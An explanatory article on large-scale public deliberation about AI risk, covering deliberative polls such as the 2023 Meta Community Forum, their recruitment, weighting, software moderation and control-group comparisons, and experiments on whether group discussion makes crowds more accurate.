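# Mass public deliberation about AI risk: accuracy, belief change and collective judgement

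## What mass deliberation is and what it is expected to do

Deliberation means considering balanced information about a question and exchanging reasons with other people before giving a view. An opinion poll, by contrast, records whatever answer a person has ready. Mass deliberation involves many hundreds of people or more, usually in many small groups at once or through software. Most participants belong to an unselected public, meaning nobody chose them for expertise or forecasting skill. Some join through a lottery, some come from a survey company's panel, and some sign themselves up.

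Most of these exercises draw on deliberative democracy, a school of political theory which holds that laws are legitimate only if they come out of public and inclusive deliberation among equals. Some of its theorists also claim that inclusive deliberation should produce better laws and policies than a process with less discussion and fewer participants, because it pools what people know. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, Landemore endorses this claim.

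Organisers have begun to apply these methods to AI risk, the chance of serious harm from AI, from discrimination and job loss to catastrophe or human extinction. Deliberation in small groups can shift opinions, and some crowd-estimation experiments have found that it can also make answers more accurate. It is still unclear whether either effect holds when thousands of ordinary people deliberate about AI risk.

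### Mini-publics, citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Much organised deliberation takes place in mini-publics. A mini-public is a group of citizens who deliberate on behalf of the population and are usually chosen by lot to resemble it. France convened 21 mini-publics in 2019 as part of the Great National Debate, President Macron's response to the Yellow Vest protests. About 1,400 randomly selected people had a day and a half to discuss a national agenda that included taxation and the ecological transition.

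A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several sessions and writes recommendations. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they looked at bias, transparency, accuracy and the environmental footprint of data centres, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Participants in another assembly on AI settled on five major issues and called on politicians to act without delay, according to a report published by EPFL (2025), the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* reports over 1,000 deliberative processes of this general kind worldwide.

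A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample before and after briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts. Its main result is the difference between the two sets of answers. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) summarises its aim as revealing what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it more deeply.

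Fishkin and his colleagues describe a large example in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*. In 2021 a sample of 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy online in 104 small groups, after reading a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. A control group of 661 comparable people answered the same surveys but did not deliberate, which made it possible to distinguish the effect of the discussions from the effect of the summer's news. The deliberators' answers changed significantly on 66 of the 72 policy questions.

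Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes one such discussion, which its reporter listened to, held on the same Stanford software. The group of about twelve included a retired police sergeant from Galveston, a nurse from Albuquerque and a mother of three. An automated moderator prompted the discussion and kept it moving. The nurse thought its voice belonged to a Stanford staff member.

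### Size against depth

A real exchange of views requires a small group, because everyone needs time to speak. If each person speaks for 45 seconds, a group of ten hears everyone in seven and a half minutes, while a single meeting of 1,000 people would need twelve and a half hours for one round. Landemore estimates that deliberation becomes impossible somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people. Open consultations avoid this limit because participants don't talk with one another. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes the result as a trade-off in which small groups achieve genuine exchange but include few people, while referendums, online consultations and public comment periods include many more people in less depth.

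The French debate included 21 assemblies drawn by lot, some 10,000 local meetings attended by around 500,000 people, and a government website that collected 1.9 million contributions. The website gave contributors no way to discuss anything. The local meetings allowed discussion, but they had no facilitators to share out speaking time, and they attracted a disproportionate number of retired people, men and Macron sympathisers. The lower-income workers from the urban fringes who had started the protests were largely missing. Landemore estimates that about 1.5% of the population took part directly.

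Fishkin has long argued that a mini-public, if it is a good sample, shows what everyone would think under good conditions, so most people need not attend. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if deliberation changes the participants' minds, many of those left out will disagree with the outcome and will not feel that it represents them. Her objection is strongest when a mini-public works best, because the more its members learn and reconsider, the further their views move from those of the people they represent. This is one reason to bring far more people into the discussion.

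### Three ways of enlarging deliberation

McKinney and Chwalisz (2025), in *Five Dimensions of Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, distinguish five meanings of "scaling": involving more people, holding more processes, working at higher levels of government, having more impact and improving the quality of discussion. Organisers who want to involve more people have three main options, which they often combine.

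Mass deliberation can be run as many small groups in parallel. Each group talks as a mini-public would, and the organisers add groups instead of enlarging them. On Stanford's online platform, a room typically holds 5 to 12 people, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026). Software manages the queue of speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts people who have stayed silent and intervenes when someone is uncivil, so organisers can add rooms without adding moderators. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* mentions an earlier global poll with more than 6,300 deliberators from 32 countries. In principle, there is no limit to the number of rooms. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once proposed a "Deliberation Day" on which the whole United States would meet in small groups before a national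 election. The weakness of this format is that people don't hear the arguments made in other rooms.

**Statement voting.** A statement-voting platform is software that lets people submit short statements and vote on those of others, without conversation. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) describes an exercise on AI risk. In June 2023 the organisers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they most wanted ensured as AI is made safe for the public. Participants saw statements two at a time and picked the one they preferred, and the software ranked all 136 by wins and losses. The top statement, one of 44 written by participants, was a warning against relying on systems that people do not understand. This kind of exercise is quick and open to any number of voters, but nobody has to give a reason or answer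 one, so it meets only part of the definition of deliberation. The choice of statements also limits what it can find. The organisers removed any they could not act on, including one saying that humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all, so the ranking does not show how many people would have liked to stop.

In **conversation run or mediated by AI**, a language model does some of the talking or carries views between people. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists tasks such models can do, including summarising thousands of contributions, translating in real time, finding areas of agreement and helping people express positions they struggle to put into words. Cyril Velikanov, a retired Russian engineer, has proposed "Mass Online Deliberation", which would place perhaps hundreds of thousands of people in one virtual room. Everyone would address the whole community,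 and algorithms would cluster the proposals to help readers navigate them. Landemore doubts that the exchange would stay deliberative at that size. She suspects that most people might scroll through the comments and make minor edits. Weinberg warns that current summarising tools make participants sound more united than they were.

### Accuracy, belief change and collective judgement

Supporters of mass deliberation often say it produces "better" or "more considered" opinions, which can refer to several results. Accuracy is how close an answer or forecast is to a truth that can be checked. Belief change is the difference between a person's answers before and after deliberation, in either direction. A collective judgement is the single answer, ranking or recommendation that organisers draw from many people's views by a stated rule, such as a majority vote or an average. An exercise can produce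 any of these without the others.

Suppose five people guess how many sweets are in a jar that holds 500. Their guesses are 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700. The average is 500, because the low guesses cancel the high ones. Then a confident member of the group argues for 800, and everyone moves halfway towards that figure. The guesses are now 550, 600, 650, 700 and 750. The group agrees more closely than before, but its average has risen from 500 to 650, and the average individual error has risen from 120 to 150. All five guesses are now too high. Error in the same direction across a crowd is called shared bias, and averaging cannot remove it, however many people join.

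Agreement is therefore a poor sign of accuracy. An experiment with AI agents, not people, illustrates this. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human groups' discussions of a logic puzzle with AI agents, each starting from one participant's initial answer. In a version of the puzzle whose answer the models could not have memorised, groups of agents in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

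One of the few before-and-after measurements of views on extinction risk comes from a book event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk, then answered a moderator's counterarguments and the audience's questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after. Of these, 29 raised their estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points. This shift in a group's average, called net change, can hide much of the individual movement because increases and decreases offset each other.

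Confidence also rose, most of all among people new to the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. The data don't show which of them moved towards the truth. The event was also not a full deliberation, because the audience had chosen to come, there were no small groups and no control group, and the speaker was an author of the study. After the event, the median estimate was 70% and the mean was 57%, so the crowd's collective judgement depends on the rule used to combine the answers.

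### Facts, forecasts and value choices

Which of these outcomes matters depends on what people are asked. Some questions about AI risk are factual. For example, "What is a hallucination in a chatbot?" has a correct answer (a fluent output that is false or made up), and a quiz can test whether participants know it after a briefing. Other questions call for forecasts, such as "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100?" These also have true answers, but people can learn them only by waiting, in this case until long after they need the answer. Still other questions are value choices, such as how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

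Only factual claims and forecasts can be judged for accuracy. Suppose everyone in a group accepts that a two-year pause in AI development would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4%. One member may think the pause worthwhile and another may not, perhaps because it would also delay new medicines. No later discovery could prove either wrong. On such a question, deliberation can make sure that people understand what they would gain and give up, and that they have heard from those who would be worse off.

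Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides the work similarly. Xiyue considers an assembly well suited to deciding how much risk a society is prepared to bear, but not to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information too dangerous to share. Live policy questions usually involve both value judgements and technical ones. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity to help slow the race between AI companies and between governments. How fast to go is a value choice, but any sensible answer depends on forecasts of the risks at each speed. An assembly badly misinformed about those risks could reach a sincere, well-argued and mistaken conclusion.

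### How little of the evidence concerns catastrophe

Besides the Harvard event, a few exercises have asked people directly about catastrophic AI risk, but each lacks some part of mass deliberation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a structured exchange in 2023 about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. It involved 22 people, recruited because they disagreed strongly, and nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* drew on a much larger group, who read arguments but did not discuss them. Their mean probability of doom was 24% and the median was 11%. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience at a public Munk Debate agreed that AI is an existential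 threat before hearing four experts argue on stage. The audience voted again afterwards.

None of these exercises took a large unselected public through balanced briefing and small-group discussion of catastrophe and compared it with a control group. Deliberative polls with that design have dealt with other matters, such as climate policy. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one about how chatbots should behave towards their users. Most claims about mass deliberation on AI catastrophe are therefore inferences from deliberation on other subjects. These inferences are weakest for accuracy, because a poll about policy proposals has no correct answers to score participants against.

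## How a mass deliberation is designed and run

A deliberative poll begins with recruitment and a first survey. Participants are then briefed, meet in small groups and put questions to experts. They then take a final survey, and the organisers compare their results with those of a control group.

The Meta Community Forum of October 2023 went through all these stages on a question about AI. Meta, Facebook's parent company, sponsored it and chose the four countries, Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, which all have many Meta users. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed the method, working with the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a behavioural science consultancy. Over the weekend of 28 and 29 October, participants considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should deal with their users, such as whether a chatbot should draw on past conversations or may act as a romantic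 partner. The proposals concerned milder AI risks (loss of privacy, deception and bias) rather than catastrophe.

Chang and colleagues published figures for most stages, so readers can see where errors can enter. They treat the forum as four separate national deliberations because each country had its own sample and language.

### Recruitment

The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults from its opt-in online survey panels, and 5,476 of them, about a third, said they would like to join a series of online discussions. The organisers set aside 1,502 of these volunteers as controls and invited the other 3,974. Of those invited, 1,545 took part, almost twice as many as the organisers had planned. Turnout ranged from 32% in Brazil to 44% in Spain. Of the controls, 1,108 completed the second survey.

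An opt-in panel like YouGov's is quick to use, and the company can select a sample that matches the population on traits such as age and education. But it can invite only people who have internet access and have chosen to answer surveys for a polling company.

Recruitment by lot avoids this problem by starting from a list that covers almost everyone, such as a population register. Invitations go to people chosen at random, who can still decline. The organisers of a Finnish citizens' parliament drew a random sample of 30,000 people, and 671 took part, about 2%. Some organisers hold a second lottery among those who accept, to restore the population's mix of ages, genders and regions. The Finnish rate is not comparable with the Meta forum's higher turnout, because it counts nearly everyone who might refuse, while most such people were already missing from YouGov's panel before the first interview.

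An open call lets anyone join. It can attract very large numbers of people, as the French government's website did in 2019, and it is a good way to collect arguments and ideas. But it is the weakest method for measuring public opinion, because people with strong views or time to spare are the most likely to respond, and an organised group can send its members to take part. The organisers usually don't know how many people saw the invitation and ignored it, so they cannot calculate a response rate.

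### Selection error

Whichever method organisers use, the people who come may think differently from those who stay away. The resulting error depends on how different the two groups are and on how many people stay away. Call the share taking part r, the participants' mean P and the non-participants' mean N. The mean of the whole group is then r × P + (1 − r) × N. Subtracting this from the participants' mean gives the selection error:

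selection error = (1 − r) × (P − N)

In the Meta forum, 9.4% of the people interviewed took part (r = 0.094). Suppose 60% of participants supported a proposal but only 50% of non-participants did. The forum would report 60% support, while support among everyone interviewed would be about 51%, an error of about 9 points (0.906 × 10).

Size alone does little to make a mass deliberation more representative, because the number of participants does not appear in the formula. If YouGov had interviewed ten times as many people and 9.4% of them had taken part, the forum would have had more than 15,000 participants and the same 9-point error. The larger sample would reduce random fluctuation, so the wrong answer would look more precise. Raising the share who take part to 50% would reduce the error in this example to 5 points.

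The 10-point gap is only an illustration, because nobody has published the real figure. Chang and colleagues compare the participants with the control group, but everyone in the control group had also volunteered. They don't compare either group with the 10,868 people who told YouGov they were not interested. That comparison would come close to measuring the gap directly, though it would miss the earlier selection, when people decided whether to join YouGov's panel.

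### Weighting

Pollsters try to correct a lopsided sample by counting some people's answers more heavily than others'. Suppose graduates make up 60% of a sample but 40% of the population. Each graduate's answer is weighted by 40/60, or 0.67, and each non-graduate's by 60/40, or 1.5. If 70% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates support a proposal, the raw result is 62% support and the weighted result is 58%.

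YouGov used raking to match the sample to the population on several traits. Raking adjusts the weights until the sample matches on one trait, then does the same for the next, and repeats the cycle until all the traits match at once. For the Meta forum, YouGov raked on education and on the combination of age and gender, and in the United States also on race. It weighted participants and controls separately.

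Weighting can correct only for traits that are measured and included. In the Meta forum, chatbot use was probably the most important trait left out. About 60% of participants had used ChatGPT or something similar before the event, and people who already liked chatbots may have been more willing to spend a weekend discussing them. American users were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than non-users to favour letting people use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance. If only 40% of Americans of the same age, gender, race and education had used one, a 25-point gap between users and non-users would make the forum overstate support by 5 points, even after perfect weighting on the other traits.

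Chang and colleagues write that weighting makes the results generalisable to each country's population. That is true only if, within each category of age, gender and education, the people who took part think like those who didn't, which the weighting procedure can't check.

### The first survey and the briefing

Participants and controls answered the first survey before anyone received a briefing. They rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), or could answer "don't know". The survey included a short quiz on how chatbots work.

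Participants then received background materials that set out each proposal with its advantages and drawbacks. BIT developed educational materials to give people who had never used a chatbot the same starting point as those who had. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts for the later question sessions. The organisers also showed video versions during the event, which helped anyone who had not done the reading. The control group received none of these materials.

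The briefing matters more in a mass deliberation than in a single citizens' assembly. An assembly of 40 people can call extra witnesses when it finds a gap. At the Meta forum, 166 small groups worked from the same text, which was the only information they all had in common. A mistake or missing argument in it would have reached every group, so the briefing is a possible source of shared bias.

### Small groups on the Stanford platform

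An in-person deliberative poll typically brings 200 to 300 people to one place, with a trained facilitator for every small group. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform uses video rooms instead of a venue, and software does most of the facilitator's work. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), written by the platform's builders, reports more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025. It lists 54 deliberations with at least 100 people each, including later ones on AI agents and frontier AI. The description below covers the software as of 2026, but the Meta forum already used its main functions.

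The software waits until enough people are online, then assigns them to rooms at random, filling one room after another. Latecomers often land together in the last rooms, so the mixing is not quite random. The organisers originally assigned rooms in advance, but they could not predict who would turn up, and some rooms ended up much fuller than others. After instructions and a round of introductions, the group starts on its first topic, with arguments for and against displayed beside the video.

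Everyone's microphone is off until they click a button to speak. If nobody is talking, they can speak for 45 seconds; otherwise they join a queue that the whole room can see. The previous speaker can rejoin only at the back. Someone with an urgent point can break in for 15 seconds, while the current speaker's clock stops. The builders also tried a queue that gave some people priority to equalise speaking time. It was slightly fairer, but participants preferred a queue whose order they could follow.

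When a room has been silent for 20 seconds, the software sends everyone in it a message inviting them to speak. It sends a private invitation to anyone who has said nothing for about three minutes. Some of these messages quote the argument from the briefing that the group has discussed least. The software withholds a random share of the messages so that its builders can estimate whether the messages work.

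Participants largely decide when to change topic. Anyone can call a vote, and the group moves on if at least two people agree and they make up more than half of those who respond. As the time for a topic runs out, the software prompts the group to consider whether it has covered all the arguments. At 120% of the allotted time, the software normally moves the group on regardless, so that all rooms finish together.

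The software transcribes speech as it happens, scores it for abusive language and checks it against a list of words. When it flags a remark, or when a participant reports someone as abusive or off-topic, the others in the room vote on it. The result goes to human supervisors, who decide whether to message, mute or remove the person. The system needs far fewer than one staff member per room, because a few people can watch all the rooms from a dashboard and listen in unseen.

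### What software moderation leaves out

The software follows the rules that Stanford gives its human moderators, who must not express opinions, add outside information, sum up the discussion, push for agreement or correct false statements. The software does no fact-checking. This protects the group from a moderator's bias, but a confident falsehood stands unless another participant challenges it or an expert addresses it later. That may matter little when participants are asked what they prefer, but it would matter more when they forecast AI risk, because one wrong claim about what current systems can do might sway the whole group.

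Two experiments, neither about AI, have tested whether replacing a human moderator with software changes the outcome. In Finland, researchers randomly assigned people to discuss drug policy and motoring taxes in person with a human moderator, on an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. According to Gelauff and colleagues, opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. Results were mostly the same in a study of agricultural policy in Nepal, which used an audio-only version and had more technical difficulties. Software moderation is therefore a reasonable substitute if the aim is to reproduce the opinion changes of an in-person event, but the experiments don't show that any of the formats made people's opinions more accurate.

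Meeting online also has drawbacks that an opinion survey would not measure. Participants can't chat over coffee or lunch, and in the builders' experience, much of the mutual understanding at in-person events develops during those breaks. People without a quiet room, a good internet connection or confidence with computers may struggle to take part.

### How much discussion each person gets

The Meta forum scheduled 3.8 hours of small-group discussion, not counting the sessions with experts. The platform's records show 1,602 people assigned to at least one room, slightly more than the 1,545 who also completed both surveys. Those 1,602 people spent a total of 3,243 hours in the rooms, an average of about two hours each, or little more than half of the scheduled discussion time.

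Two hours in a group of ten would give each person at most 12 minutes to speak. If every group covered all 38 proposals in the scheduled 3.8 hours, it had six minutes for each, minus time for instructions and writing questions. Six minutes is enough for eight turns of 45 seconds, so some people in a group of ten would have had no chance to speak on a given proposal. Something close to this happened at an earlier event on the same platform, a 2021 deliberation at American colleges, where *Beyond Polarization* found that on average 28% of the people in a room said nothing about a given topic.

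### Questions to experts and the final survey

Near the end of each discussion, the groups at the Meta forum wrote questions for the experts. On the current version of the platform, this takes 15 minutes. Each person submits one question, and everyone ranks the list. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person places it. The group then improves the wording, starting with the highest-ranked question, and votes twice to choose the two questions it will send.

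A panel cannot answer two questions from each of several dozen rooms. The newest version of the software groups similar questions and selects a short list to represent them, either in participants' own words or in an AI-written version. The list is ready within minutes, so participants can go straight from their rooms to the plenary session.

The plenary session gives participants their main chance to check what they heard in their groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* calls the panelists at the Meta forum "competing experts". Hearing opposing experts shows people where specialists disagree. After the last session, participants answered the survey again.

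### Comparison with a control group

People who take the same survey twice change their answers for many reasons besides deliberation. They may have seen the news, or the first survey may have prompted them to think about something they had not considered. Some simply tick a neighbouring number the second time. The Meta forum's control group read no briefing and joined no discussion, yet its spread of opinion narrowed on nearly all of the 44 questions that *Beyond Polarization* examined.

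A comparison of participants before and after would count all such changes as effects of deliberation. The usual remedy is called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change among controls from the change among participants:

difference-in-differences = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal at the Meta forum was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service even if the user is not informed. American participants' average rating of it fell by 0.96, from 5.11 to 4.15, while the control group's fell by 0.37, from 5.14 to 4.77. The difference-in-differences is about −0.6, so more than a third of the participants' shift would probably have happened without the forum.

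The same proposal produced quite different results elsewhere:

| Country | Participants, before and after | Controls, before and after | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |
| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.07 → 4.85 | −0.49 |
| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 |

German participants moved almost as far as the Americans, but the German controls moved about half as far on their own, and chance could explain the remaining difference. Without a control group, the German shift would have looked like a clear effect. In Brazil the controls moved slightly in the opposite direction, so the estimated effect is a little larger than the participants' shift of 1.06 points.

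Chang and colleagues made 144 such calculations, one for each of the 36 proposals in each of the four countries. Thirty were statistically significant: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. At the threshold they used, about seven would be significant by chance even if the forum had no effect. Deliberation therefore did change some opinions, but on most proposals the participants' average did not move detectably more than the controls'. Samples of around 400 participants per country may have been too small to detect modest effects.

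### How far the control group can be trusted

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the forum, participants and controls would have changed by the same amount. Random assignment is the best way to make that plausible, and *Beyond Polarization* describes the assignment on this platform as random. But many people dropped out afterwards, especially from the forum group. Only 39% of those invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the controls completed their second survey. Because participants had to give up a weekend and controls only had to fill in a form, the participants may have been more interested in AI, or more open to changing their minds.

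The organisers could have reduced this problem by sending the final survey to everyone they had invited, but they sent it only to the attendees and the controls. Comparing all the invited volunteers with all the controls would have kept the two randomly assigned groups intact, although the absentees would have diluted the measured effect.

The groups seem to have differed before the forum began. In Germany, participants and controls gave significantly different initial ratings to 13 of the 36 proposals, and the largest gap was 1.1 points. Even a gap too small to be significant can distort the estimated effect. American participants first rated the use of past conversations, with the user informed and able to delete them, at 6.98, while the controls rated it at 7.49. Both groups finished at 7.50. This is calculated as a significant effect of 0.51, although the participants only caught up with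 people who had not deliberated. They may have learned something that the controls already knew, or their first average may have been low by chance.

The comparison also can't show which part of the event changed people's minds. Participants read the briefing, talked in groups and heard experts, and the controls did none of these. Some participants also tried a chatbot, and the share who had used one rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the country. To isolate the effect of discussion, organisers would need another group that received only the briefing.

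### What participants learned

The quiz was the only part of the Meta forum that measured accuracy, because only its questions had correct answers. Its five questions, all answered in the briefing, covered what chatbots can be used for, their challenges, how they work, what a hallucination is and the data used to train language models.

Scores rose on 19 of the 20 combinations of country and question. The biggest gains came on the meaning of "hallucination". In Germany the share answering correctly rose from 39.5% to 60.0%, and in Brazil it rose by 7.4 percentage points. The one loss was also in Brazil, where correct answers on how chatbots work fell from 38.2% to 36.5%. On questions with a single right answer, "don't know" responses fell as scores rose. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that people mostly learned something new rather than gave up a false belief. That is encouraging,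 but learning something new is easier than giving up a false belief, and many people may come to a deliberation on AI risk with firm and mistaken ideas.

The final scores were still low. More than half of the participants answered correctly in only four of the 20 cases. After the weekend, 37% of American participants could pick out the accurate description of how a chatbot works, and 24% knew what kind of data language models train on. Chang and colleagues give no quiz scores for the controls, some of whom may have looked up the answers after the first survey. Participants therefore knew more at the end, but it is unclear how much of the gain was due to the forum.

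Meta's public account does not distinguish learning from changing one's mind. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, writes that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5% on some questions". In the Stanford results, 20.5 points is the increase in the share of German participants who knew the definition of hallucination. No country's overall support for a proposal changed by as much.

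### What participants concluded

Participants left with a somewhat better opinion of AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States, 56% to 61% in Germany, 66% to 75% in Spain and 78% to 82% in Brazil. But agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points in both Spain and the United States. Chang and colleagues report no matching figures for the controls, so the forum may not have caused the more positive view. The forum was also about how chatbots are used and behave, so its results are weak evidence of how opinions would change after a weekend discussing catastrophic AI risk.

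In judging the proposals, participants cared most about whether users know what is happening and have some control over it. By the end, between 25% and 38% in each country supported the use of past conversations without the user's knowledge, compared with 78% to 88% if the user would be informed and could delete the history. Similarly, majorities in all four countries accepted human-like chatbots if the user is informed, but fewer than a quarter did if the user is not.

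Participants also came to want chatbots to identify themselves less often. At first, a third of Americans wanted a reminder with every answer, which was their most popular option. Afterwards, 19% did, and more people chose a notice at registration or an occasional reminder. The control group did not shift in the same way. Participants seem to have still believed that users should know they are talking to a chatbot, but changed their minds about how often to remind them after considering what constant reminders would be like.

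Other views stayed much the same. Before and after the forum, roughly 70% to 80% in each country wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship and avoid romance. Slim to moderate majorities thought people should be able to use a chatbot's help in their relationships if the other person knows, and support for this proposal changed almost identically among participants and controls in every country. Chang and colleagues count these stable opinions as findings too, because people kept them after hearing opposing arguments.

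Individuals can change their answers even when the average stays stable. *Beyond Polarization* tested this by ranking people from least to most supportive on each question and measuring how well they kept their places. Participants changed places more than controls did on 41 of the 44 questions, but the difference was modest. On a typical question, two participants picked at random had a 66% chance of being in the same order after the forum as before, compared with 69% for two controls. Even the controls, who only answered a survey twice, changed places a great deal. Much of the change in any one person's answers is therefore noise, and only comparisons across hundreds of people can isolate the part that deliberation adds.

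Participants enjoyed the event, and in every country they rated the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10. But they could only rate the proposals they were given, which were all about how chatbots should behave, on the assumption that companies would keep building them. Participants also raised job losses from AI as a risk, but none of the proposals dealt with jobs.

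## Does discussion make large crowds more accurate?

Several teams have tested whether discussion brings people closer to the truth by asking hundreds or thousands of participants questions with known answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. None of the questions concerned AI, so the results show how discussion can change a crowd's errors on subjects that are much easier to check than AI risk.

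A crowd can estimate a quantity accurately without discussing it. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) describes how Francis Galton collected 784 guesses of the weight of a slaughtered ox at a farmers' fair. The median was more accurate than most of the guesses. Psychologists call this the wisdom of crowds, and it works because high and low guesses cancel out. The traditional advice has been to keep people apart, because people who hear one another's guesses may start to make the same mistakes.

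### How individual errors combine

Whether discussion helps depends on which errors it reduces. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, and write each person's answer as

answer = truth + b + e

Here b is the shared bias and e is a personal error that varies from person to person. The personal errors average zero, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the answers are spread. Averaging all n answers partly cancels the personal errors but leaves b unchanged. The expected squared error of the average is therefore b² plus the variance of the average personal error.

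If everyone answers independently, that variance is σ²/n. Discussion complicates the sum, because people who have talked to each other tend to make similar errors. Suppose they talk in groups of k, the personal errors of any two members of a group have a correlation of ρ, and the groups have no contact with one another. The variance of the sum of all the personal errors is then nσ², plus ρσ² for every pairing of a person with a fellow member. Each of the n people has k − 1 fellow members, which makes n(k − 1) pairings, counting each pair once from either side. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average, so

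expected squared error = b² + (σ²/n)[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The square root of this is a typical error in the original units. For example, suppose people estimate the height of a tower. Their estimates are 30 metres too high on average (b = 30), with a spread of 60 metres (σ = 60). They then discuss the question in groups of five.

| Case | b | σ | ρ | Typical error of 10 people | Typical error of 1,000 people |
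|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 30 | 60 | 0 | 35.5 | 30.1 |
| Discussion cuts bias and spread | 15 | 40 | 0.5 | 26.6 | 15.2 |
| Discussion cuts only spread | 30 | 40 | 0.5 | 37.1 | 30.1 |
| Discussion cuts only bias | 15 | 60 | 0.5 | 36.1 | 15.4 |

Without discussion, increasing the group from 10 people to 1,000 reduces the typical error only from 35.5 to 30.1 metres, because nearly all the remaining error is shared bias. If discussion halves the bias, it also roughly halves the error of the group of 1,000, whatever happens to the spread. If discussion reduces only the spread, the group of 1,000 is no more accurate, and the group of 10 is slightly less accurate because its members' answers have become too similar for their errors to cancel well.

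With ρ = 0.5 and groups of five, the expression in square brackets equals 3, so 1,000 people who have talked provide as much independent information as 333 who have not. A similar loss would matter a great deal in a crowd of ten, but it hardly matters in a crowd of 1,000. In a very large crowd, discussion can improve the average only by reducing shared bias.

The formula also assumes that the groups make their errors independently, but a slanted briefing given to every group would push their answers in the same direction. Suppose discussion halves the bias from 30 metres to 15, but the briefing raises every answer by 20. The bias is then 35 metres and the typical error of the 1,000 is 35.1, worse than if they had never met. Adding more groups would not reduce this bias. Using the same AI mediator in every group could also introduce a shared error.

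### Groups of five at a live event

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that a speaker ran with 5,180 audience members during his talk at a 2015 TEDx event in Buenos Aires. People first wrote down answers to eight general-knowledge questions, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. A sixth person in each group recorded the answers without joining in. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone. Only 280 of the 946 possible groups handed in complete answers, so the main results come from 1,400 people.

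The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 individual first answers. Averaging 1,400 independent answers removes almost all of the personal error, so most of the remaining error must have been shared bias, and the group answers must have contained much less of it. Navajas and colleagues also measured the bias directly and found that the group answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first answers, although the statistical evidence for this comparison is modest (p = 0.03).

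A single group was no more accurate than the average of five independent people, and two groups were no more accurate than ten such people. The advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged three or more groups. After the discussion, answers became more similar within each group, but the groups' averages moved further apart. This helps to explain why more groups were needed, because one group might settle on a figure that was too high and another on one that was too low, and averaging them could cancel the errors.

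Sampling people from many groups gives a more accurate average than taking everyone from a few. When the researchers averaged revised answers from people in different groups, the error was 26% lower, on average, than when they used the same number of people from complete groups. The average of just five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of every first answer in the auditorium. This is a reason to keep groups separate in mass deliberation, even though participants then miss the arguments made in other groups.

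Having a second try explains little of the gain. On the four questions that the groups did not discuss, the second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of talking, because people also had an extra minute to think about the questions they discussed.

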